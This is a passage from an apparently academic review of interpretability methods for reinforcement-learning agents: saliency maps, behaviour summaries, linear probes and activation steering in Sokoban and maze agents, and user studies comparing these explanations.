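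In Breakout they compared four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. All the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance had noticeably improved. Later, agents trained with DQN or a variant of it had about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with the other two algorithms.

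The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents that attended to the bricks lost almost all of their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the agents. This is much better evidence than a single map, because the prediction could have failed and the recoloured score and wall served as a control. It shows that the agents that attended to the bricks depended on how the bricks looked, but it doesn't show what they used the bricks for.

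In another experiment, the researchers built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents still gave it some attention. When they could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one that had received more attention, but they sometimes pursued the unrewarded one too. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

Their third example is less convincing. A simulated arm learned to press buttons that were always in the same place, and relied more on sensed joint positions than on visual input. Agents trained with moving buttons paid significantly more attention to the buttons, which Beylier and colleagues take as a sign that the first group had overfitted. But the agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4, and any competent agent would pay more attention to a button that moved. A more direct test would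 be to move the buttons for an agent trained on fixed ones and check whether it still presses them.

The method also requires someone to choose the objects in advance. An agent might respond to the distance between two objects or to the speed of one, and neither has its own pixels for the method to add up. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their profiles with causal tests.

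### What a map leaves out

A saliency map doesn't show what the agent will do next. Greydanus and colleagues' formula squares the change in the agent's output, which removes the direction of the change, so a ghost can be equally bright whether Pac-Man is fleeing from it or chasing it. Even a map of the chosen action may show that the power pill affected the move to the right, but not whether the agent will eat the pill at once or wait beside it.

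A saliency map also doesn't show why an object matters to the agent. In Amidar, the map highlighted the score. The agent could have learned that a rising score means more reward, or it could have been using the score to look up its next move, and these two cases would need different corrections.

A map of the current frame also misses whatever the agent remembers. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking their agents' memory values by 1 per cent and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The measurement also does not show what the memory contained.

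## How probing works and what it found in trained agents

Greydanus and colleagues could measure when an agent's memory mattered, but they couldn't tell what it contained. Researchers have since used probes to read some of that content, most convincingly in agents that play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible.

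In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network of a Sokoban agent that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Even so, agents of this type solve more levels when researchers make them wait before moving, as if they were using the time to plan.

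This network has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

### From a concept to a probe

Bush and colleagues built their probes as follows:

1. **Choose a concept.** They guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of what will happen on each square. One concept was the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square: up, down, left, right or never. The other was the direction of the agent's own next step onto the square.
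2. **Label the states.** Both concepts depend on what the agent does later. The researchers therefore ran it for 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 moves), then went back and labelled every square at every step.
3. **Record the activations.** For each labelled square, they stored the 32 numbers that the network held in memory just before it chose a move.
4. **Fit the probe.** For each class k, the probe multiplies the activations g by a list of weights and adds up the results: score = w_k · g. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels. Five classes and 32 activations need only 160 weights, so the probe has little room to memorise its examples.
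5. **Test it on new levels.** They used another 1,000 episodes, on levels that had played no part in fitting the probes.

For example, suppose the network stores two numbers for a square, 1 and 2, and the probe has only two classes. If the weights are (2, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "never", the scores are 0 and 1. The probe therefore predicts "never", meaning that no box should leave this square again.

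### Scores and baselines

The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each class separately using F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For the class "up", precision P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "up" squares that the probe labels "up".

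A probe might also score well because the answer is easy to work out from the board. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the activations. If this baseline did equally well, the score would be no evidence of what the agent had computed. The table shows the results for the network's last layer, using probes that took either one square or a block of nine as input.

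| Concept and probe size | Four directions, activations | Four directions, raw board | "Never", activations | "Never", raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push, 1 square | 0.81–0.88 | 0–0.31 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Box push, 9 squares | 0.92–0.93 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Agent's step, 1 square | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Agent's step, 9 squares | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

One square of the raw board shows only what is on it now, such as a wall or a box, so the single-square baseline was bound to do badly. The nine-square probes are a fairer comparison, and the probes on activations still did much better than those on the raw board. The extra squares helped the baseline much more than they helped the probes on activations. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network stores information about each square at that square's own position.

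They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, using probes for its actions one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than the raw-board baseline, despite having 64 times as many weights. The agent apparently stores no such list, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

Even when a probe beats the baseline, the agent's moves may not depend on the information the probe decodes. For example, the agent also estimates its future reward, and since each step carries a small penalty, that estimate depends on how far it still has to walk. A network could in principle work out a route only to make this estimate, while a different part of it chose the moves.

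### Reading a plan before the agent carries it out

Applying a probe to every square at once produces a map of arrows. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they often showed a complete solution very early in the episode. The mistakes were mostly in the agent's own route between pushes.

The maps also changed before the agent acted. In one level, the arrows first showed a box being pushed down a corridor by the shortest route to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes through the network, a longer route replaced this one. In other levels, two boxes started with paths to the same target, and then one of the paths switched to a free target.

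Bush and colleagues designed these levels and picked the examples, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. Their numerical evidence comes from 1,000 episodes in which they made the agent wait five steps before moving. The probes' F1 scores rose during the wait, so the decoded plan was getting closer to what the agent later did.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent with the same design and probed it on harder levels. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 of 86.4 per cent. It correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened, in a game limited to 120 steps. They left the first five steps of each episode out of the probe's training data because the plan was still forming.

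### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses a concept, researchers change the activations and watch what it does. Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

In the two-number example, adding the "left" weights (2, −1) to the activations (1, 2) gives (3, 1). The score for "left" rises from 0 to 5 and the score for "never" falls from 1 to −2, so the probe now predicts a push to the left. If the agent relies on the same information, its behaviour should change to match.

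Bush and colleagues designed 50 levels that each had a short and a long route. In 25 of them, the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 25, for pushing a box to a target. They rotated and mirrored these to get 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction it took. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of a similar size.

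| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between random sets. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes be enough to keep the agent from taking it. The probe weights still did better in every case, by 25 to 77 percentage points.

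The same method could also make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocked the way to a second box. The agent solved none of these levels unless it had time to wait. With the right weights added to its activations, it solved such levels without waiting. This is stronger evidence than making it take a detour, because a random disturbance is less likely to produce a correct solution.

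A probe can be most accurate at one layer while changes to another layer have more effect on the agent's behaviour. In a nine-layer version of the agent, probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but changing layer 6 redirected boxes much more often. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers carry the plan and only one of them revises it.

### Why the two Sokoban papers got different effects

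Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a more precise edit. Adding a fixed set of weights can change a score by too much or too little, so they made the smallest change that would raise the score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations and p holds the probe's weights for the desired class. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other classes to zero. They tested this on states from the standard "hard" levels and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

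| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure counts a success if at least one of the alternative directions works without getting the box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent usually ignored edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The measure is generous because it allows up to three attempts.

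The probe for the next box had the second-highest F1 score, but changing what it read hardly affected the agent. A probe can therefore score well on information that the agent seems hardly to use. The agent may still use it, though, because the researchers edited only the square that the box, target or agent was on, and the rest of the memory still contradicted the change.

The two papers seem to disagree completely about the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in up to 98.8 per cent of cases, and Taufeeque and colleagues in 7.1 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues, who revised their paper to respond to the other one, argue that their test is more rigorous because it used 24,000 cases from difficult levels instead of 200 handmade "toy" levels. They also report that only their more precise edit had any effect on the difficult levels. However, they wrongly suggest that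 Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes only on toy levels. Bush and colleagues used the handmade levels for the interventions, but tested the probes on standard, though easier, levels.

The results of Bush and colleagues and of Taufeeque and colleagues are probably compatible. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, both routes led to the same boxes, so changing the agent's route didn't interfere with its plan for the boxes. They also blocked the whole short route at every step, and they redirected the agent much less often without this block. Taufeeque and colleagues could also steer their agent's steps in a simple level with two equally good paths, but they conclude that the box plan takes priority and the agent's own route fits around it. Both groups found that editing the box plan changes behaviour, and the size of the change depends on the level and on how much of the plan the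 researchers edit.

### Planning and searching

The papers also disagree about how the agent arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They saw several paths growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and compare this to a known method called bidirectional search. When a blocked route disappears, they interpret this as a sign that the agent has evaluated it.

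Taufeeque and colleagues accept that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating each one and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network holds several competing plans at the same time or attaches a value to each. They also found only a weak correlation between the waiting time the agent needed on each level and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense, but add that it might be searching in a way they didn't test for.

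Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An agent that extends a path, meets an obstacle and backs up has evaluated the path in Bush and colleagues' sense, but it hasn't compared the values of rival plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that something like this happens. It went beyond probes and worked out part of the calculation from the network's weights. The network has "path channels", sets of activations that each stand for pushing a box in one direction. The weights between these channels extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from the goal. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can form.

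This supports Bush and colleagues' description of how the paths grow. It also shows how the agent could drop a blocked route without comparing finished plans, which would fit Taufeeque and colleagues' failure to find any values. The three papers are not entirely independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all of them.

### What waiting and pacing added

The behavioural evidence came first. Researchers suspected planning because the agent benefited from waiting. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests on medium-difficulty levels, six steps of forced waiting raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The agent solved some levels it had previously failed and failed a smaller number it had previously solved. In the newly solved levels, without the wait, it had put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

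Bush and colleagues found that, over the first 50 million steps of training, versions of the agent with higher probe scores also gained more from waiting. We would expect this correlation if the agent used the decoded plans, but an agent improves in many ways as it trains, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

Taufeeque and colleagues used their probe to explain a habit that looks like a mistake. Their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step cost it reward. A person watching clips might well call this indecision, as viewers did when Amitai and Amir's frog hopped back and forth between logs. The researchers suspected that the agent was giving itself time to improve its plan, and they checked this in several ways:

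- **Plan quality:** at the start of a circle, the probe's F1 was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points a step, compared with 0.60 outside circles.
- **Forced waiting:** six steps of waiting removed about 75 per cent of the circles that began in the first five steps.
- **Replacement:** when the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.
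- **Retraining:** they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agents did so instead of walking in circles.

Together these make a convincing case, though the researchers think a small share of the circles were accidents. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently pacing. Its F1 was 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering "yes", so the network doesn't seem to represent pacing clearly. Someone who had only read the activations could easily have missed the pacing.

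### The maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had the same kind of problem as the CoinRun agents. During training, its cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They first examined how the agent behaved when the cheese was elsewhere, using 5,239 mazes in which it had to choose at some junction between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

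The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the junction to the cheese in a straight line, and from the junction to the cheese along the maze's paths. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the path distance, so cheese just behind a wall could apparently attract the agent even when the route to it was long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

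They then looked for activations that track the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They didn't train a probe, so the evidence that these channels matter comes from the results of changing them.

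In one test, researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the junction changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, or the 11 per cent figure would be close to zero.

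Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. It then headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a maze, they took the probability of each action on the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the agent's probability of taking each step along the path to the target square averaged 0.647 across all targets when the researchers edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a step, the agent has less than a 3 per cent chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, though it could still arrive after a detour. Squares near the usual route to the top-right corner were the easiest targets. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network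 must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They also recorded the activations for the same maze with and without cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. If each vector simply set how strongly the agent pursued its target, adding and subtracting it should both have changed the agent's behaviour.

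### Concepts that nobody thought to label

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of. Bush and colleagues ran into this with an agent for Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game. They first probed for the direction of the agent's next step onto each square, which had worked in Sokoban, and found little. They later found they could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. If they had stopped at the first probe, they might have concluded that this agent didn't plan. They call the result very preliminary, and the 16-step limit would need a fresh test because they found it by trial and error.

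Chess has a much longer list of concepts to look for, because players have been naming them for centuries. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Bush and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that networks represent concepts in a form linear probes can read. Schut and colleagues later avoided the need for a ready-made list by looking for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not already have, which they then tried to teach to grandmasters. But Bush and colleagues point out that most such research tests whether a network represents particular concepts, not whether it has an ability such as planning.

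Another way to search without labels is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on their Sokoban agent, though a person still had to work out what each feature meant. They found features for targets, solved boxes and the agent's next move, but single channels of the original network already represented all of these about as clearly.

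Probes and interventions also require access to the network's activations, which an outsider studying a company's agent may not have. An arrow map describes only one state, so measuring how often an agent changes its decision about a corridor still requires running it through many levels.

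## What direct comparisons of the methods show

Few researchers have given people different kinds of explanation for the same agents and measured which helped more. Those who have done so compared clips, saliency maps and the agent's own predictions of reward, but not probes.

### Clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of clips and saliency maps, using the three Pac-Man agents they had trained on different rewards. They recruited 133 people online and split them into four groups. Two groups watched clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected, and the other two watched clips from random moments of play. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting over the video.

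Each summary had five clips, each running from ten states before the chosen moment to ten states after it, for a total of about 14 seconds of play per agent. The saliency maps came from a version of LRP that follows only the most relevant neuron through most of the image-processing layers, so it highlights a few areas instead of most of the screen.

These are the average results for two of the tasks:

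| Clips shown | Better agent chosen (out of 3) | Key-object score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random, with maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Selected | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Selected, with maps | 2.13 | 2.55 |

The key-object score is people's total points for all three agents, minus half a point or one point for each wrong choice.

Without saliency maps, selected clips helped people choose the better agent significantly more often than random clips did (p = 0.014). People who saw only random clips learned very little, scoring close to the 1.5 correct choices out of 3 expected from guessing. When both groups had maps, the advantage of selected clips was smaller and not significant (p = 0.180). On the key-object task, selected clips led to significantly higher scores both with and without maps.

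As in Amir and Amir's experiments, the random clips varied between participants, with ten sets for each agent, but the selected clips apparently did not. Part of the difference may therefore be due to which clips happened to be selected.

Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. The closest result was among people who saw random clips, where the group with maps scored 1.95 on choosing between agents and the group without maps scored 1.63 (p = 0.062). But the group with maps had key-object scores about half as high. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the key-object score, which gave p = 0.965. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give about 0.07, so the maps may have misled people.

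The maps did affect what people wrote about the agents. Among people who saw selected clips, written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from people noticing that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. The answer key included a point for this observation for every agent, so people could earn it by reporting where the green highlighting was. The observation is correct, and the clips alone don't show it, but it doesn't help distinguish the agents' strategies. People who saw selected clips were better at identifying what each agent was pursuing, such as power pills or blue ghosts.

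Many participants seem to have ignored the saliency maps. When participants explained their answers about strategy, fewer than one in three explanations mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did when they compared agents. Others may have misread the maps. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what mattered.

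The maps were also part of the problem. Huber and colleagues found that the maps changed too little when they replaced the weights in the network's last layers with random ones, and they conclude that the maps do not distinguish well between actions. The study therefore tested one rather weak kind of saliency map.

People who had studied or researched AI may have benefited more from the saliency maps. When shown selected clips, they chose the better agent on average 2.5 times out of 3 with maps and 1.6 times without. But each group had only four or five people, so this is only a reason to run a larger study. Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heat maps may suit debugging better than explaining an agent to its users.

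### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could name the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent from four kinds of explanation:

- a video of a similar situation from the agent's training, which Dataset Similarity Explanation had retrieved;
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps;
- a sentence stating the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA.

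Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each explanation. The last two columns of the table combine the answers that people marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

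With the videos, 44 people correctly named at least three of the four goals, compared with at most nine with any other explanation. People using the saliency maps did no better than guessing, which would give 25 per cent correct answers, yet they were confident in nearly half of their answers. Confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right with every explanation except the videos.

Accuracy also depended on the agent's goal. With videos, accuracy was highest for the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent) and lowest for the one that ate dots (40.5 per cent). For the agent rewarded for dying quickly, 45 of 100 answers were correct, and most of the wrong answers were the hunter or the agent that tried to survive.

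Only the agent that tried to die had negative predicted rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. They did so 50.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30 per cent, which is not much better than guessing.

The sentence about the next action did well only for the agent that tried to survive (46.5 per cent correct). This was partly because people favoured that answer, choosing it in 144 of 400 cases (36 per cent) although it was correct in only 100. Someone who chose it that often regardless of the evidence would get 36 per cent of the questions about that agent right. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

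With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, because if everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴).

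Each video in the study was a single clip matched to the agent's current situation, not a behaviour summary, so the study doesn't show that behaviour summaries beat saliency maps by 30 percentage points. It also had no condition with a random video, so it isn't clear how much the matching helped.

Questions about an agent's goals also favour explanations that show what happens next. The video showed several seconds of play, while the map covered one frame and one action. Questions about what an agent responds to can favour maps instead, as in Greydanus and colleagues' experiment with hint pixels.

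Saliency maps have not had a clear advantage for predicting an agent's next action, even though this task is closer to what they explain. Iyer and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, found that people predicted Pac-Man's behaviour equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots.

### Breaking the reward into parts

Some researchers have replaced saliency maps with a more direct account of the agent's motives. In reward decomposition, a developer divides the reward into named parts and trains the network to estimate a separate Q-value for each. The agent then acts on their sum:

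Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for each part of the reward. The viewer sees the separate values as a bar chart. For example, these might be an agent's estimates at a junction:

| Action | Pellets | Power pills | Blue ghosts | Dying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

The agent goes right. The totals show only that it slightly prefers that direction, but the bars show that it expects enough reward from a power pill to accept a greater risk of dying.

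In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues combined these reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS. They tested 127 people on driving agents and 159 on Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without the bars. For each pair of rewards, such as speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane, they said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

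The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in driving. When people had the bars, showing important rather than random moments made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues suggest that showing important moments still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. 55 per cent of people ranked these correctly when they saw bars on important moments, compared with 44 per cent when they saw bars on random ones. With clips alone, 26 per cent ranked them correctly using HIGHLIGHTS and 18 per cent using random clips.

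Their other example is less encouraging. HIGHLIGHTS helped people see that one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than pellets, but even in the best group only 31 per cent got this right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

The experiment favoured the bars in several ways. People with bars saw still images, while the others watched videos, so the format may account for part of the difference. The question also asked people to compare the same quantities that the bars displayed. In Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers by watching the agents and looking at their Q-values, so the answer key came partly from the numbers in the charts. Gyevnar and Towers describe a similar problem, in which an explanation reveals the answer to the question used to test it.

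Reward decomposition also requires the developer to build separate outputs into the network before training, so it can't explain an ordinary agent that someone else has already trained.

### Reward bars and saliency maps together

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars with saliency maps. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, saw bars, maps, both or neither.

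These maps avoided one weakness of blurring because the program changed an object in a way that made sense in the game, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30 per cent. It then measured how much each reward bar changed.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Huber and colleagues found a similar effect of maps on written descriptions, and the two results together make a small benefit more plausible than either does alone.

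The bars revealed a fault that nobody could have seen in a clip. The agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never attacked an ally if it had another option. The training algorithm had caused this by including the effects of the random actions the agent took while exploring. The estimates still included those effects after training, when the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

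The evidence that saliency maps revealed something different is weaker. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed, ten had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so a split of ten to five could easily be chance.

No type of explanation was consistently best for predicting the agent's next move. People made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so it could only help with later predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. One participant with both tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target. Another participant, who had neither, picked the weakest enemy and was right.

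At another point, the agent's decision depended mainly on its own health, and everyone who had only the reward bars predicted it wrongly. Some people who had both the bars and the saliency maps used the maps to work out the answer.

Having both explanations also slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from bars alone and maps alone. The group with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

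### Graphs of a whole policy

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison, but without clips or saliency maps. Its agent steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. The local explanation estimates the reward the agent can expect from an action in a particular state and the risk that it will break a safety rule. The global explanation is a graph that groups similar states, describes each group in English and shows the agent's actions as arrows. xSRL adds the reward and risk estimates to this graph.

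The study had 270 participants, with 30 in each of nine groups. Each group saw one type of explanation for one of three agents. An attacker forced the agent to take dangerous actions, and participants saw the agent both with and without a safety mechanism. They said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it would do this and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
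|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (both) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph was more useful than the numbers, and adding the numbers to the graph made little difference. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but they report no significance tests for these results. One of their results must also be wrong. They give an accuracy of 40.2 per cent for the graph with one of the protected agents, but the average in the table would require about 67.8 per cent.

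When people tried to choose the safer of two agents, no explanation was consistently best. For one safety mechanism, 40 per cent chose correctly with the numbers, 83 per cent with the graph and 70 per cent with both. For another, 93 per cent chose correctly with the numbers, 90 per cent with the graph and 90 per cent with both.

Participants also watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack and succeeding with protection. Some of their correct answers may have come from these videos, since the graphs were not very accurate. For the protected agents, the action in the graph matched the agent's real action only 32 to 34 per cent of the time. The study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell how well people would have done from the videos alone.

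### The missing comparison with probes

A brief search turned up no study that tests clips and probes on the same agent to see which helps people understand it better. Taufeeque and colleagues studied their Sokoban agent's pacing using both its behaviour and a probe, but they used each to answer a different part of the question.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. They then used two methods on the same transcripts to look for changes in the model's behaviour during training. In one, a language model summarised the games and proposed what had changed. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder.

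These features came from a different language model as it read the transcripts, not from the activations of the agent that played the games. Both methods therefore studied the agent's behaviour, and neither probed its activations.

To test the proposals, Yan and colleagues gave language models two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. They counted a proposal as useful if it significantly improved the models' answers. Of the proposals from summaries, 3 of 14 met this standard, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 26 of 29 from groups of related features. One of the most useful proposals was that the agent increasingly corrected itself mid-thought.

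The test favours features because each passage was only 250 tokens long. A habit like self-correction can appear in a passage that short, but a plan to make a pact and later break it usually can't. Three experts had rated the proposals from summaries highly, but in a later user study Yan and colleagues found that most of these proposals, and even some features that had seemed helpful, could be worse than useless to people. The other studies also found that people's liking for an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them.

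Without a direct test, one can still compare what clips, saliency maps and probes are for and how well researchers have supported them:

| | Behaviour summary | Saliency map | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What does the agent do in these situations? | Which parts of this input affect this output? | Can a simple model read this concept from the activations? |
| Access needed | Recorded play, and usually Q-values to select the clips | The agent's outputs for altered inputs, or its weights and activations | The activations, with a label for the concept in each state |
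| Labour | Little to produce; viewers have to watch the clips and infer a strategy | Little per frame; someone has to choose the frames and interpret the maps | Choosing and labelling a concept, training the probe and building a baseline |
| Typical error | Inferring one goal when the clips fit several, or treating selected moments as typical | Giving a bright area a meaning without testing it, as Atrey and colleagues found in many papers | Assuming that the agent uses whatever the probe can read |
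| Best evidence | User studies in which selected clips helped people choose between agents and identify their goals | Greydanus and colleagues' planted hint pixels, and Beylier and colleagues' test with recoloured bricks | Bush and colleagues' changes to a Sokoban agent's plan, which redirected it far more often than random changes did |

The last row can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments measured different things. The user studies of clips tested whether people understood an agent, while Bush and colleagues tested whether a network used certain information. A person might still struggle to predict the agent's moves from their arrow maps. A developer who reads activations fluently may also gain more from a probe than the people recruited online would.

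### Seeking power pills or passing them

The following example, in which the agent and all its results are invented, shows how the three methods would deal with the same question. A developer has trained an agent on the ordinary Ms. Pac-Man score and finds that it eats most of the power pills. The agent may be seeking them out, or it may eat them only because they lie along corridors full of pellets.

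In a HIGHLIGHTS summary, Pac-Man eats a power pill in four of the five clips. This is poor evidence that the agent seeks them out, because the algorithm picks moments when the choice of action matters a lot, and many of those will be near power pills. The developer therefore searches the recordings for junctions with a power pill in one direction and more pellets in the other. She finds 50, and the agent turns towards the power pill at 41 of them.

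An agent that only followed pellets would usually have gone the other way, so this behaviour counts against the idea that the agent was just following pellets. But in these recordings the power pills are always near the corners of the maze, so the agent may have learned to visit corners, as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right.

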